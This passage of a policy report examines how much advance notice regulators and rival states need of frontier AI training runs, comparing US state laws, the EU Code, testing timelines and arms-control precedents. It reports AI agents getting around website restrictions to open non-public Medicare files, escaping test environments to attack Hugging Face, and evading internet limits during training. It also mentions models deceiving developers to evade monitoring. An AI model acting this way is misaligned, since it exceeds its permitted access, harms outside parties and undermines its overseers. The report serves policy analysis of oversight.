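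A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. If it publishes the parameters, other people will have copies that nobody can recall, so the regulator has to act before release.

### Reports due at release

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later reinforcement learning (RL). None of these laws requires a developer to report that it has finished training.

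California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a major change to one it has already released. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

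The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose almost the same duty. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. The main deadlines differ as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report on a new model | By release | By release | By release |
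| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state accepts | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule, apparently with the state's agreement |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred |
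| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

A developer is allowed to publish the report at the moment of release, so the state may have no time to react. The report still helps people check the developer's claims or decide whether to use the model.

All three laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. This includes releasing it to a few selected customers, but not giving it to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company could share a finished model with several partners for "early testing" and delay its transparency report, although the state could dispute whether testing was the main purpose. If the company keeps the model for its own staff, the duty to publish the report never applies.

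The European Union's Code of Practice also ties its main report to release, requiring signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the report covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced the model's systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories must go through the Code's risk-management process before major deployment decisions, including significant updates to an existing model.

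By this stage the EU usually knows more than the American states, because the provider should already have notified the Commission that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the provider in the example run sends that notice on day 13, finishes training on day 120 and releases the model on day 210. The Commission then knows about the model 197 days before its release. But the notice doesn't have to say when training will finish, and the Model Report may arrive just before day 210, so the Commission may not know for three months that the model is finished.

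### Using a model before releasing it

A company's staff can start using a model as soon as it is good enough, which may be before training is complete. In the three states, a large developer must send officials a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is the only regular report under these laws from which a state could learn about a model before its release.

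How long the state waits for a summary depends on when the developer finishes its assessment and how often it reports. If the developer finishes its assessment A days after internal use begins and sends summaries every P days, the state receives the summary between A and A + P days after that use begins.

| Reporting schedule | Assessment ready when use begins | Assessment ready 30 days later |
|---|---|---|
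| Every 3 months | 0 to 91 days | 30 to 121 days |
| Every 6 months | 0 to 183 days | 30 to 213 days |
| Every year | 0 to 365 days | 30 to 395 days |

Under the standard schedule, a company that takes a month to assess its model could use it for about four months before the state receives any report. In 91 days alone, the chips in the example could do three-quarters of another run of the same size. If the finished model helped the company's researchers design that run, the next model might be nearly ready before the state received the first summary.

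California lets the developer set a different schedule by informing the state in writing, as long as the schedule is reasonable. New York has to agree to any change, so the longer delays in the table are less likely there.

The laws set no deadline for the assessment itself. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively. It therefore cannot ignore internal use, but it has considerable control over when it produces an assessment to summarise. Anthropic's own policy is stricter in one respect, because it sets a 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model.

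Smaller companies do not have to send these summaries. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and use it internally for years without sending one.

New York also forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models or training runs, so it doesn't give advance notice of training. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. Illinois has a similar requirement with annual renewal.

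Illinois's audits will come much later than the summaries. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The developer must publish the audit, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

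The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Suppose audits begin each January, take 90 days and cover the previous year. If a company started using a model internally on 1 February 2028, the first audit to cover that use might not be public until May 2029, 15 months later. Audits can discourage a company from skipping its assessments, but they are far too slow to give warning of a particular model.

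### Theft and other incidents

Incident reports are due much sooner, but only certain events require them. The three states count the theft of a model's parameters as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An earlier version of New York's law would have covered any unauthorised access to the parameters, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a similar narrowing of SB 53, whose sponsors limited some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm.

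Suppose a thief copies the example model on day 130, ten days after training ends, and first injures someone with it on day 300. Even if the company notices the theft immediately, the state's deadline for reporting it does not start until day 300, unless the theft also falls into another category. By then, the thief has had the model for 170 days. Requiring actual harm spares officials many reports of minor breaches, but it makes little sense for stolen parameters, because officials would want to warn other agencies before anyone used them.

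The EU Code does better here because its five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach applies even if no one is injured. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes this deadline.

The state laws may also miss incidents early in training. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which the example run passes on day 24. A developer could argue that an incident on day 20 did not involve a frontier model, even though the developer planned to use five times the threshold.

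A developer must report one type of incident even if it causes no harm: a model deceiving the developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Employees may also warn the authorities before the company does. California protects staff who work on these risks if they have reasonable cause to warn of a specific and substantial danger, whether or not the company has released the model.

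Penalties are small compared with the cost of a large run. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, leaving the chips idle for 30 days would cost an estimated $77 million, so the maximum fine equals the cost of about nine idle hours. A company may care more about the publicity than the fine.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the restrictions on an Australian government website and opened non-public files. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

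OpenAI's message to the Australian government reported an incident, not a training run, but the case shows how separate delays add up. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event | Days since the agent got in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
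| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier training and evaluations | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

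More than two-thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. It found the breach in a review it began only after another incident in July, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Australian government did not detect the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why.

OpenAI then took almost four more weeks to tell the government. It said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The state laws deal with this problem sensibly by calling for a short first report that the developer can amend later.

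The government then added to the delay. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took 12 days to contact the company for details. A designated government contact for urgent AI incidents would probably have shortened that wait.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the activity on 15 August, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 18 August, 61 days after the breach. California's 15-day limit would have required one by 30 August, 73 days after the breach. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its agents to shorten the 58 days between the breach and its discovery.

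The state laws would probably not have required a report anyway, because nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage seems to have been far short of catastrophic. Any report would also have gone to state officials. SB 53 lets those officials pass incident reports to the federal government and other California bodies, but does not mention foreign governments.

### Are late reports enough?

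There is a reasonable case for waiting until a model is finished. The regulator can then test the model itself instead of relying on forecasts or checkpoints, and can test the safeguards the developer plans to use.

Reporting later also leads to less wasted work. In an earlier example, developers announced 20 runs and started 12. If they finished 10 and released 6 models, a regulator that waited for release would have only 6 to review. However, the companies might be using the 4 unreleased models internally every day, and the regulator would never learn of them through a rule tied to release.

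A third advantage is that reports made after training reveal less to competitors, who can see when a model comes out anyway. This advantage is smaller if developers can report confidentially. All three states already exempt summaries of internal-use risk from their public-records laws, so they could presumably exempt completion dates too.

If the only danger came from releasing the model to the public, a late report could be enough, provided it came long enough before release. Take the earlier assumption that the regulator's response time is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 150 days, and suppose the developer reports on the day training ends. The regulator's chance of acting before release then depends on how long the developer waits:

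| Days from completion to release | Report on the day of completion | Report on the day of release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 25% | 0% |
| 90 | 50% | 0% |
| 150 | 100% | 0% |

The regulator might respond faster than this, since delaying a release is simpler than stopping a run. But existing laws allow a report on release day, which is too late however fast the regulator responds. A standstill period between completion and release would help much more than an earlier report alone, because without one the developer could shorten the gap.

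The case for late reports is harder to apply to internal use. In the example above, the state would learn about a finished model up to four months sooner from a completion notice than from a quarterly summary. The notice would need a clear trigger, though, because a company may keep adding RL to a model and never call it finished. The state could require notice when pre-training ends or when employees first use the model for anything other than testing, whichever comes first. New York might be able to do this without a new law, since the RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting requirements.

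Even that notice would come too late to prevent harm during training. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the July attack on Hugging Face began after agents escaped a testing environment. In September, an agent got around internet restrictions during an OpenAI training run. If an agent in the example run broke into an outside system on day 60, the completion notice would be 60 days away. An incident report could come much sooner, but under the state laws the developer would usually have to file one only if somebody had been hurt.

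## How long a regulator needs to respond

The earlier examples assumed that a regulator's response time, R, ranged from 30 to 150 days. R is the sum of several delays, some much easier to shorten than others.

### The steps of a response

A full response has six steps. The regulator first reads the notice and decides whether it needs attention. It then asks the developer for anything missing, assesses the run or the model, and decides what to do. The developer usually has a right to answer before the decision becomes final, and may be able to appeal afterwards. Finally, the regulator delivers its order and checks that the developer obeys it.

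Some of these steps can overlap. Testers can set up their access while the developer answers questions, and lawyers can draft an order while the tests are running, although they may have to discard the draft. An appeal adds nothing to R if the order takes effect at once and stays in force while a court considers it. The hearing is harder to hold early, because the developer cannot respond to findings that the regulator has not yet made.

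A regulator can also prepare before any notice arrives by designing a form with the obvious questions, building its tests, agreeing on secure access with each developer and naming an official to read urgent messages. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the European Commission's procedures for AI models, allows the Commission to keep a standing list of independent experts and choose from it without a new selection process. The Commission still has to check each expert's independence, including any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to the choice.

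The Commission also appointed a lead scientific adviser and convened a panel of 60 independent experts before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

### Review periods outside AI

Governments already review many activities before they begin. The table gives the main periods in four areas of American law.

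| Activity | First period | Difficult cases | If the agency says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mergers (Hart-Scott-Rodino Act) | 30 days for most deals | A "second request" for information extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied | The deal may go ahead, but the government can still sue later |
| First human trials of a new drug (Food and Drug Administration rules) | 30 days | A "clinical hold" stops the trial for as long as the problem lasts | The trial may begin, unless it is already on hold |
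| New chemicals (Toxic Substances Control Act) | 90 days | Up to 90 days more | The company may not start manufacturing |
| Foreign investment (Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, CFIUS) | 45 days | 45 days of investigation, 15 more in extraordinary circumstances, then 15 for the president | Most deals can legally close, but the president can still undo them |

The agencies use the first period partly to separate easy cases from hard ones. They make a second request in only about 2% of reported mergers, whereas about half of the full notices CFIUS receives go on to the investigation stage.

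Difficult cases can take around a year. Microsoft announced its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard on 18 January 2022, and the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it on 8 December, 324 days later. A court then refused to stop the deal. Nippon Steel announced its purchase of US Steel in December 2023, and President Biden blocked it in January 2025, 382 days later. The periods in the CFIUS row add up to 120 days, but companies can restart them by withdrawing a notice and filing it again. If a 324-day review began 90 days before the start of the 120-day example run, it would end 114 days after the run finished.

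Until 2016, a company could start manufacturing a new chemical if the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not act within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to make a decision on every new chemical, so silence no longer counts as permission. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA usually missed the deadline. The change protects the public from unreviewed chemicals, but a company has to wait when the agency is late.

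The drug rules divide that risk differently. A trial can begin if the agency doesn't respond, but once the agency has imposed a hold, the trial stays stopped until the agency lifts it. The agency has to answer a complete reply from the company within 30 days, but the company still has to wait if the answer is late. This would suit AI training quite well. The regulator would need to find a reason for concern within the first period, and could then take as long as it needed to investigate.

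### How long testers have had with recent models

Before training begins there is no model to test, so the regulator's technical assessment is mostly a review of documents, which can also take weeks. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the version it had reviewed. By then METR had also received a revised version.

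Testing can begin once there is a checkpoint or a finished model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects published figures on how long outside testers had before release. An AI model did much of the research and the author only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. Companies do not disclose the testing time for many models. The table includes the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

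| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
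| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

These figures measure the time companies allowed, which may be less than testers needed. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

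The EU's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close. METR first received a checkpoint four weeks before release and spent three weeks on the evaluation.

More time does not solve every problem in testing a model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not robustly measure the length of software tasks the model could complete, because the result depended heavily on how METR handled certain attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. A government tester should not face that delay, but it could easily have the same measurement problem.

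Broader questions take longer to answer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October. METR's *Featured Research* dates the report on the first exercise to 19 May, at least seven weeks after the exercise ended. A regulator could act on preliminary findings, but it would probably want a written account before defending its decision in court.

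The American government set itself a limit close to the Code's minimum. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Drafts of the order had reportedly allowed 90 days (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). If testers need four weeks and start at once, the full 30 days leaves them two days to spare.

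Thirty days is also a maximum, and the developer need not wait for the government's conclusions. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the system gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

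OpenAI released GPT-5.6 while the agencies were still designing the framework. At the government's request, OpenAI started with a preview for a small group of partners, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. An improvised arrangement can be quick when the developer cooperates, but the regulator cannot rely on it for the next model.

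### The European Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but 24 August is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

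It is unclear how binding these requests were. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, for some AI systems a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. The law on models seems stricter, since under the European Commission's *Article 91* each request must set a period for the reply and the provider "shall supply the information requested".

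However, Euractiv reports that a company risks a fine for ignoring the Commission's requests only after it fails to answer a second one. If each request allowed 30 days, a company could stay silent for 60 days, half of the example run, before it faced that fine.

The companies seem to have answered. By 11 October, 48 days after the first requests, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It was still analysing them on 9 November, 77 days after those requests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

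Three days earlier, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes from test environments. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The new questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

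These dates are a poor guide to how fast the Commission could handle one urgent notice, because it was asking many companies about their general compliance, including copyright, and was already talking informally to some of them. Still, the longest publicly visible delay came after the companies had replied. At the same pace, a regulator that sent its questions on the first day of the example run would still be analysing the answers on day 77, with 64% of the training done.

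A formal penalty takes longer. Before fining a provider, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings, and can extend the period on request. The draft procedure set a minimum of 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The Commission can also act more quickly by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, objected that the draft gave providers no right to be heard before such an order, and argued that the AI Act does not give the Commission this power over models. If a court agreed with the second point, the Commission would lose its fastest way to respond.

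### A fast and a slow response

The next table combines this evidence into two examples. In both, each step begins when the last one ends.

| Step | Fast (days) | Slow (days) | Basis for the slow figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and sorting | 1 | 12 | Time Services Australia took to contact OpenAI about the Medicare breach |
| Missing information | 3 | 51 | The answer, correction and follow-up periods in the Commerce Department's proposal |
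| Technical assessment | 14 | 60 | METR's exercise of February to March 2026, without the time for writing it up |
| Decision | 2 | 21 | Assumption |
| Hearing | 2 | 35 | The EU's 21 days plus a two-week extension |
| Enforcement | 1 | 14 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **23** | **193** | |

The fast response assumes that the regulator has testers ready, the developer cooperates, and the law allows a very short hearing in an emergency. Its 14 days of testing match the time METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

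Technical assessment is the longest step in both cases, taking 61% of the time in the fast response and 31% in the slow one. In the slow response, waiting for the developer's information and waiting for its answer to the findings together take 86 days, or 45% of the time. Doubling a slow regulator's testing staff would therefore leave most of the delay in place.

If the slow regulator begins its assessment while the developer is still answering questions, the two steps together take 60 days instead of 111, and R falls to 142. The next table shows how much of the 120-day example run would be complete when each response took effect.

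| Response | Notice 90 days before the start | Notice on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, 23 days | Not started | 31% |
| Slow with overlap, 142 days | 43% | Finished |
| Slow, 193 days | 86% | Finished |

The fast regulator gets only half the testing time that is appropriate under the EU's Code. Allowing the full four weeks would raise R to 37 days. If notice came on day 14, the regulator would act when the run was 43% complete instead of 31%. The better evidence is worth this fairly small delay, unless the dangerous ability is likely to appear early.

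### A standing team or a longer notice

A government that wants more time can require earlier notice or respond faster. In the formulas given earlier, cutting R by a day has the same effect as adding a day to L, so the choice depends mainly on cost.

Suppose a government hires 50 specialists and agrees on its decision rules in advance. Reading a notice then takes 1 day. A better form cuts the wait for missing information to 14 days, testing takes the Code's 28 days, and the decision takes 5. The hearing takes 21 days because the developer still needs time to answer, and enforcement still takes 14. R falls from 193 days to 83.

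If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and computing, the team costs $25 million. With ten runs to review each year, that is $2.5 million per run. The earlier estimate of $77 million for 30 idle days works out to about $2.6 million a day for the chips in the example. Saving one idle day per run would therefore save developers about as much as the team costs. The government could also charge developers for the reviews. The largest American mergers already carry filing fees of more than $2 million.

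The comparison changes if longer notice doesn't leave chips idle, for example when a developer gives notice while it is still building the cluster. A standing team is more valuable for reinforcement learning runs, which can start much sooner after the developer decides to do them.

The team also needs spare capacity. If all 50 people worked on one run at a time, each taking 28 days, ten reviews would fill 77% of the year. Notices do not arrive at even intervals, and if they arrived at random, the average run would wait about 46 days before testing began, which would wipe out much of the saving. Splitting the staff into two teams of 25 would cut the average wait to less than three days, as long as the smaller teams could still finish a review in 28 days. A government that judged its testers by how busy they were would probably choose the single team, despite the longer wait.

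The drug agency's experience supports the case for agreed rules. Its regulations list the grounds for stopping a trial before it starts, including that the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks, so the agency can impose a hold without proving that the drug is dangerous. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule for developers that fail to answer questions or give testers access by a set date. This would also give developers a reason to send complete notices.

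Rules based on test results are harder to write because competent testers can finish their work without a clear number, as METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The rule therefore has to cover unclear results. Stopping the run in such cases means stopping more harmless runs, while letting it continue gives the developer less reason to help testers reach a clear answer.

A regulator also needs to check what the developer tells it. In November 2026, civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties under the AI Act depend on companies' own declarations. In the letter, which Uuk summarises, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. A team that did this continuously would have much less to check when a notice arrived.

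Hiring staff is therefore probably the better first investment for a regulator near the slow end of the range, but the regulator would still need early notice. Even the prepared regulator would need almost twelve weeks' notice to finish before a run started. If it could enforce an urgent order within a day and hold the hearing afterwards, it would need about seven.

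## How much warning rival states need

A regulator can order a developer to answer questions or stop, but a rival government has no such power over a company in another country. The rival can ask, bargain, apply pressure or attack, and its response time R depends on which it chooses.

### What a rival could do with a notice

The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of how much the rival has to believe before it acts. Most of the listed times are rough judgements.

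| Response | Time to take effect | What the rival has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 2 to 4 days | The run is larger or stranger than expected |
| Speed up its own programme | Days if it redirects chips it already has, a year or more if it has to build a data centre | The other country might pull ahead |
| Demand an inspection | Days under an existing treaty, years without one | The explanation may be false |
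| Impose sanctions | Days to order, often months or years to hurt | The run is dangerous enough to justify the cost to its own trade |
| Threaten sabotage | Days | The run could give the other country a decisive advantage |
| Carry out sabotage | Days if it has already prepared, months or longer if it hasn't | The same, with enough confidence to risk retaliation |

The Vienna Document is an agreement on military transparency among the countries of Europe, Central Asia and North America. A state that sees unusual military activity can demand an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the first state can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022 to ask about Russian forces near its border. Russia did not explain, and invaded on 24 February. Ukraine learned something from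 Russia's silence within two days, but the procedure gave it no way to stop the invasion.

Inspections can be almost as fast if a treaty already provides for them. Negotiating a treaty takes much longer. A forum post written for the Bristol AI Safety Centre adopts an earlier forecast that the United States and China would need about four years to agree on limits once their leaders were seriously alarmed, though its author first guessed one to two years. The post allows up to six months for the agreement to take effect and about six more before the first inspections. These are one person's guesses, but even the shorter ones add up to about two years, so no notice of a single run could leave enough time to negotiate a treaty and begin inspections.

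Sanctions on chip exports would do little to stop a run whose chips are already in place. Cutting off access to rented chips would work much faster. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If a Chinese developer were training on rented chips abroad, such an order could end the run as soon as the chips' owner complied.

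A rival can speed up its own programme on very little evidence, without accusing anyone or revealing what it knows, so it is likely to respond to a vague notice this way. Sabotage requires far more confidence. Suppose a government puts the harm from a rival's successful bid for dominance at 100 and the harm from retaliation at 10, and thinks sabotage works half the time. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the government thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the run is a bid for dominance.

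Governments would normally try milder steps first. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and leaves disruption until these have failed. If a rival spent 4 days asking for an explanation, 30 on an inspection, 60 on negotiations backed by sanctions, and 14 on sabotage, the whole sequence would take 108 days. A rival that heard of the 120-day example run on the day training started could complete every step 12 days before the run ended. If it heard on day 14, it would finish two days too late. A government that was frightened enough would skip some of the peaceful steps, so late notice makes force more likely.

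### How arms control chose its notice periods

Some arms-control agreements require too little notice for the recipient to prevent anything. The US–Soviet agreement of May 1988 on ballistic missile launches requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short postponement doesn't need a new message.

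The other side could not stop a test launch with a day's warning, but it only needs to make sure its radar officers do not mistake the test for an attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and feared it was a missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the operators. For this kind of notice, R is the time the message takes to reach the people who might misread the event.

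Notice periods for military exercises are longer. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The stated aim was to reduce the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation". A conference in Stockholm doubled the period to 42 days in 1986, and the Vienna Document has kept it since 1990. The 2011 version requires notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops, with separate thresholds for tanks and other equipment.

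An exercise can be cover for an invasion, so the neighbours need time to prepare as well as an explanation. Six weeks is enough for them to ask questions, send observers to the larger exercises and put their own forces on alert, though they cannot forbid the exercise. The Vienna Document also requires more warning for the largest exercises. A state planning to use more than 40,000 troops must announce this by 15 November for the calendar year after next, more than 13 months ahead.

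This would be a sensible model for AI. A treaty could require six weeks' notice of any run above its threshold and a year's notice of runs ten times larger, which developers have to plan far ahead anyway. But it would cause trouble if an AI treaty copied the Vienna Document's exception for exercises that commanders order without warning their own troops. The state has to notify the others only when such an exercise begins, so neighbours get the least notice of the exercises that look most like preparations for an attack. A similar exception for training runs arranged at short notice would cover many reinforcement learning (RL) runs.

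The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its detection times on how fast a state could turn diverted material into bomb components. Its safeguards glossary gives the figures for different materials.

| Material | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same elements in pure, unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
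| The same elements in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's detection goals get longer as the material gets harder to use, but none is shorter than the conversion time. A state that diverted metal could have weapon components about three weeks before the IAEA's deadline for detecting the diversion. The goals can still deter, because inspectors may detect the diversion well before the deadline, but they do not guarantee other countries any time to act.

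American negotiators wanted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to guarantee enough time to respond to a violation. Obama administration officials said the deal would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. If inspectors took a month to detect a violation, other governments would still have had about eleven months to respond.

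A notice of an AI run could serve either purpose. A rival that wants to intervene needs L + D to be at least as long as R, while a notice meant to avoid a misunderstanding has to arrive before the rival sees something alarming. A site for 120,000 chips draws well over 100 megawatts, and foreign analysts could watch its construction from satellites. If the first notice arrived when training started, those analysts might already have spent a year deciding what the site was for. A notice meant to reassure should therefore come while the site is being built, even if the developer can give only a rough date and size for the run.

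### Breakout time for AI

Breakout time is how long a party needs to reach the forbidden result after it abandons a limit. For AI, it depends mainly on the chips and models the party still has when it breaks the limit.

The next table assumes that the forbidden result is a model trained with the same amount of computation as the example run, and that other countries need 60 days to act once they know. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would require, so the figures only compare starting positions.

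| What the country has when it breaks the limit | Breakout time | Latest useful day of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 chips at one site and a model that needs only the 48-day RL phase | 48 days | None |
| 120,000 chips at one site, no suitable model | 120 days | Day 60 |
| The same chips at many sites, needing 60 days to bring together | 180 days | Day 120 |
| No AI chips and no factories to make them | Ten years or more | After many years |

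The last row is from Scher and colleagues, who concede that their treaty may leave too little time. It would let countries keep their chips, under monitoring, so that people could keep using existing AI. A country that broke the agreement might then build superintelligence before others could stop it. If countries instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep the chips as a compromise between safety and political feasibility.

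They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Verification helps in the second and third rows, because a country that openly expelled its inspectors would reveal its plan on the first day, leaving the others the whole breakout time to respond. Political will is harder to rely on, particularly if the United States or China breaks out. Those two would initially make up the treaty's executive council, so the council would be deadlocked and the other government would probably have to act alone.

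Breakout time also shrinks as methods improve. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate mentioned earlier, the 120-day run would take 40 days on the same chips after one year and about 13 days after two. This is one reason Scher and colleagues' treaty restricts research as well as training.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

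Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state racing to superintelligence endangers everyone else. It may be able to dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and the system may threaten everyone if it doesn't. They think this gives rivals strong reasons to stop the project, and that rivals have the means to do so. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to attempt the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

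The threat works only if rivals learn of a bid for dominance early enough to disrupt it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they may not learn of it in time. Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but this may not reveal an important advance in algorithms. They could miss a real bid, or misread the evidence and attack a harmless project.

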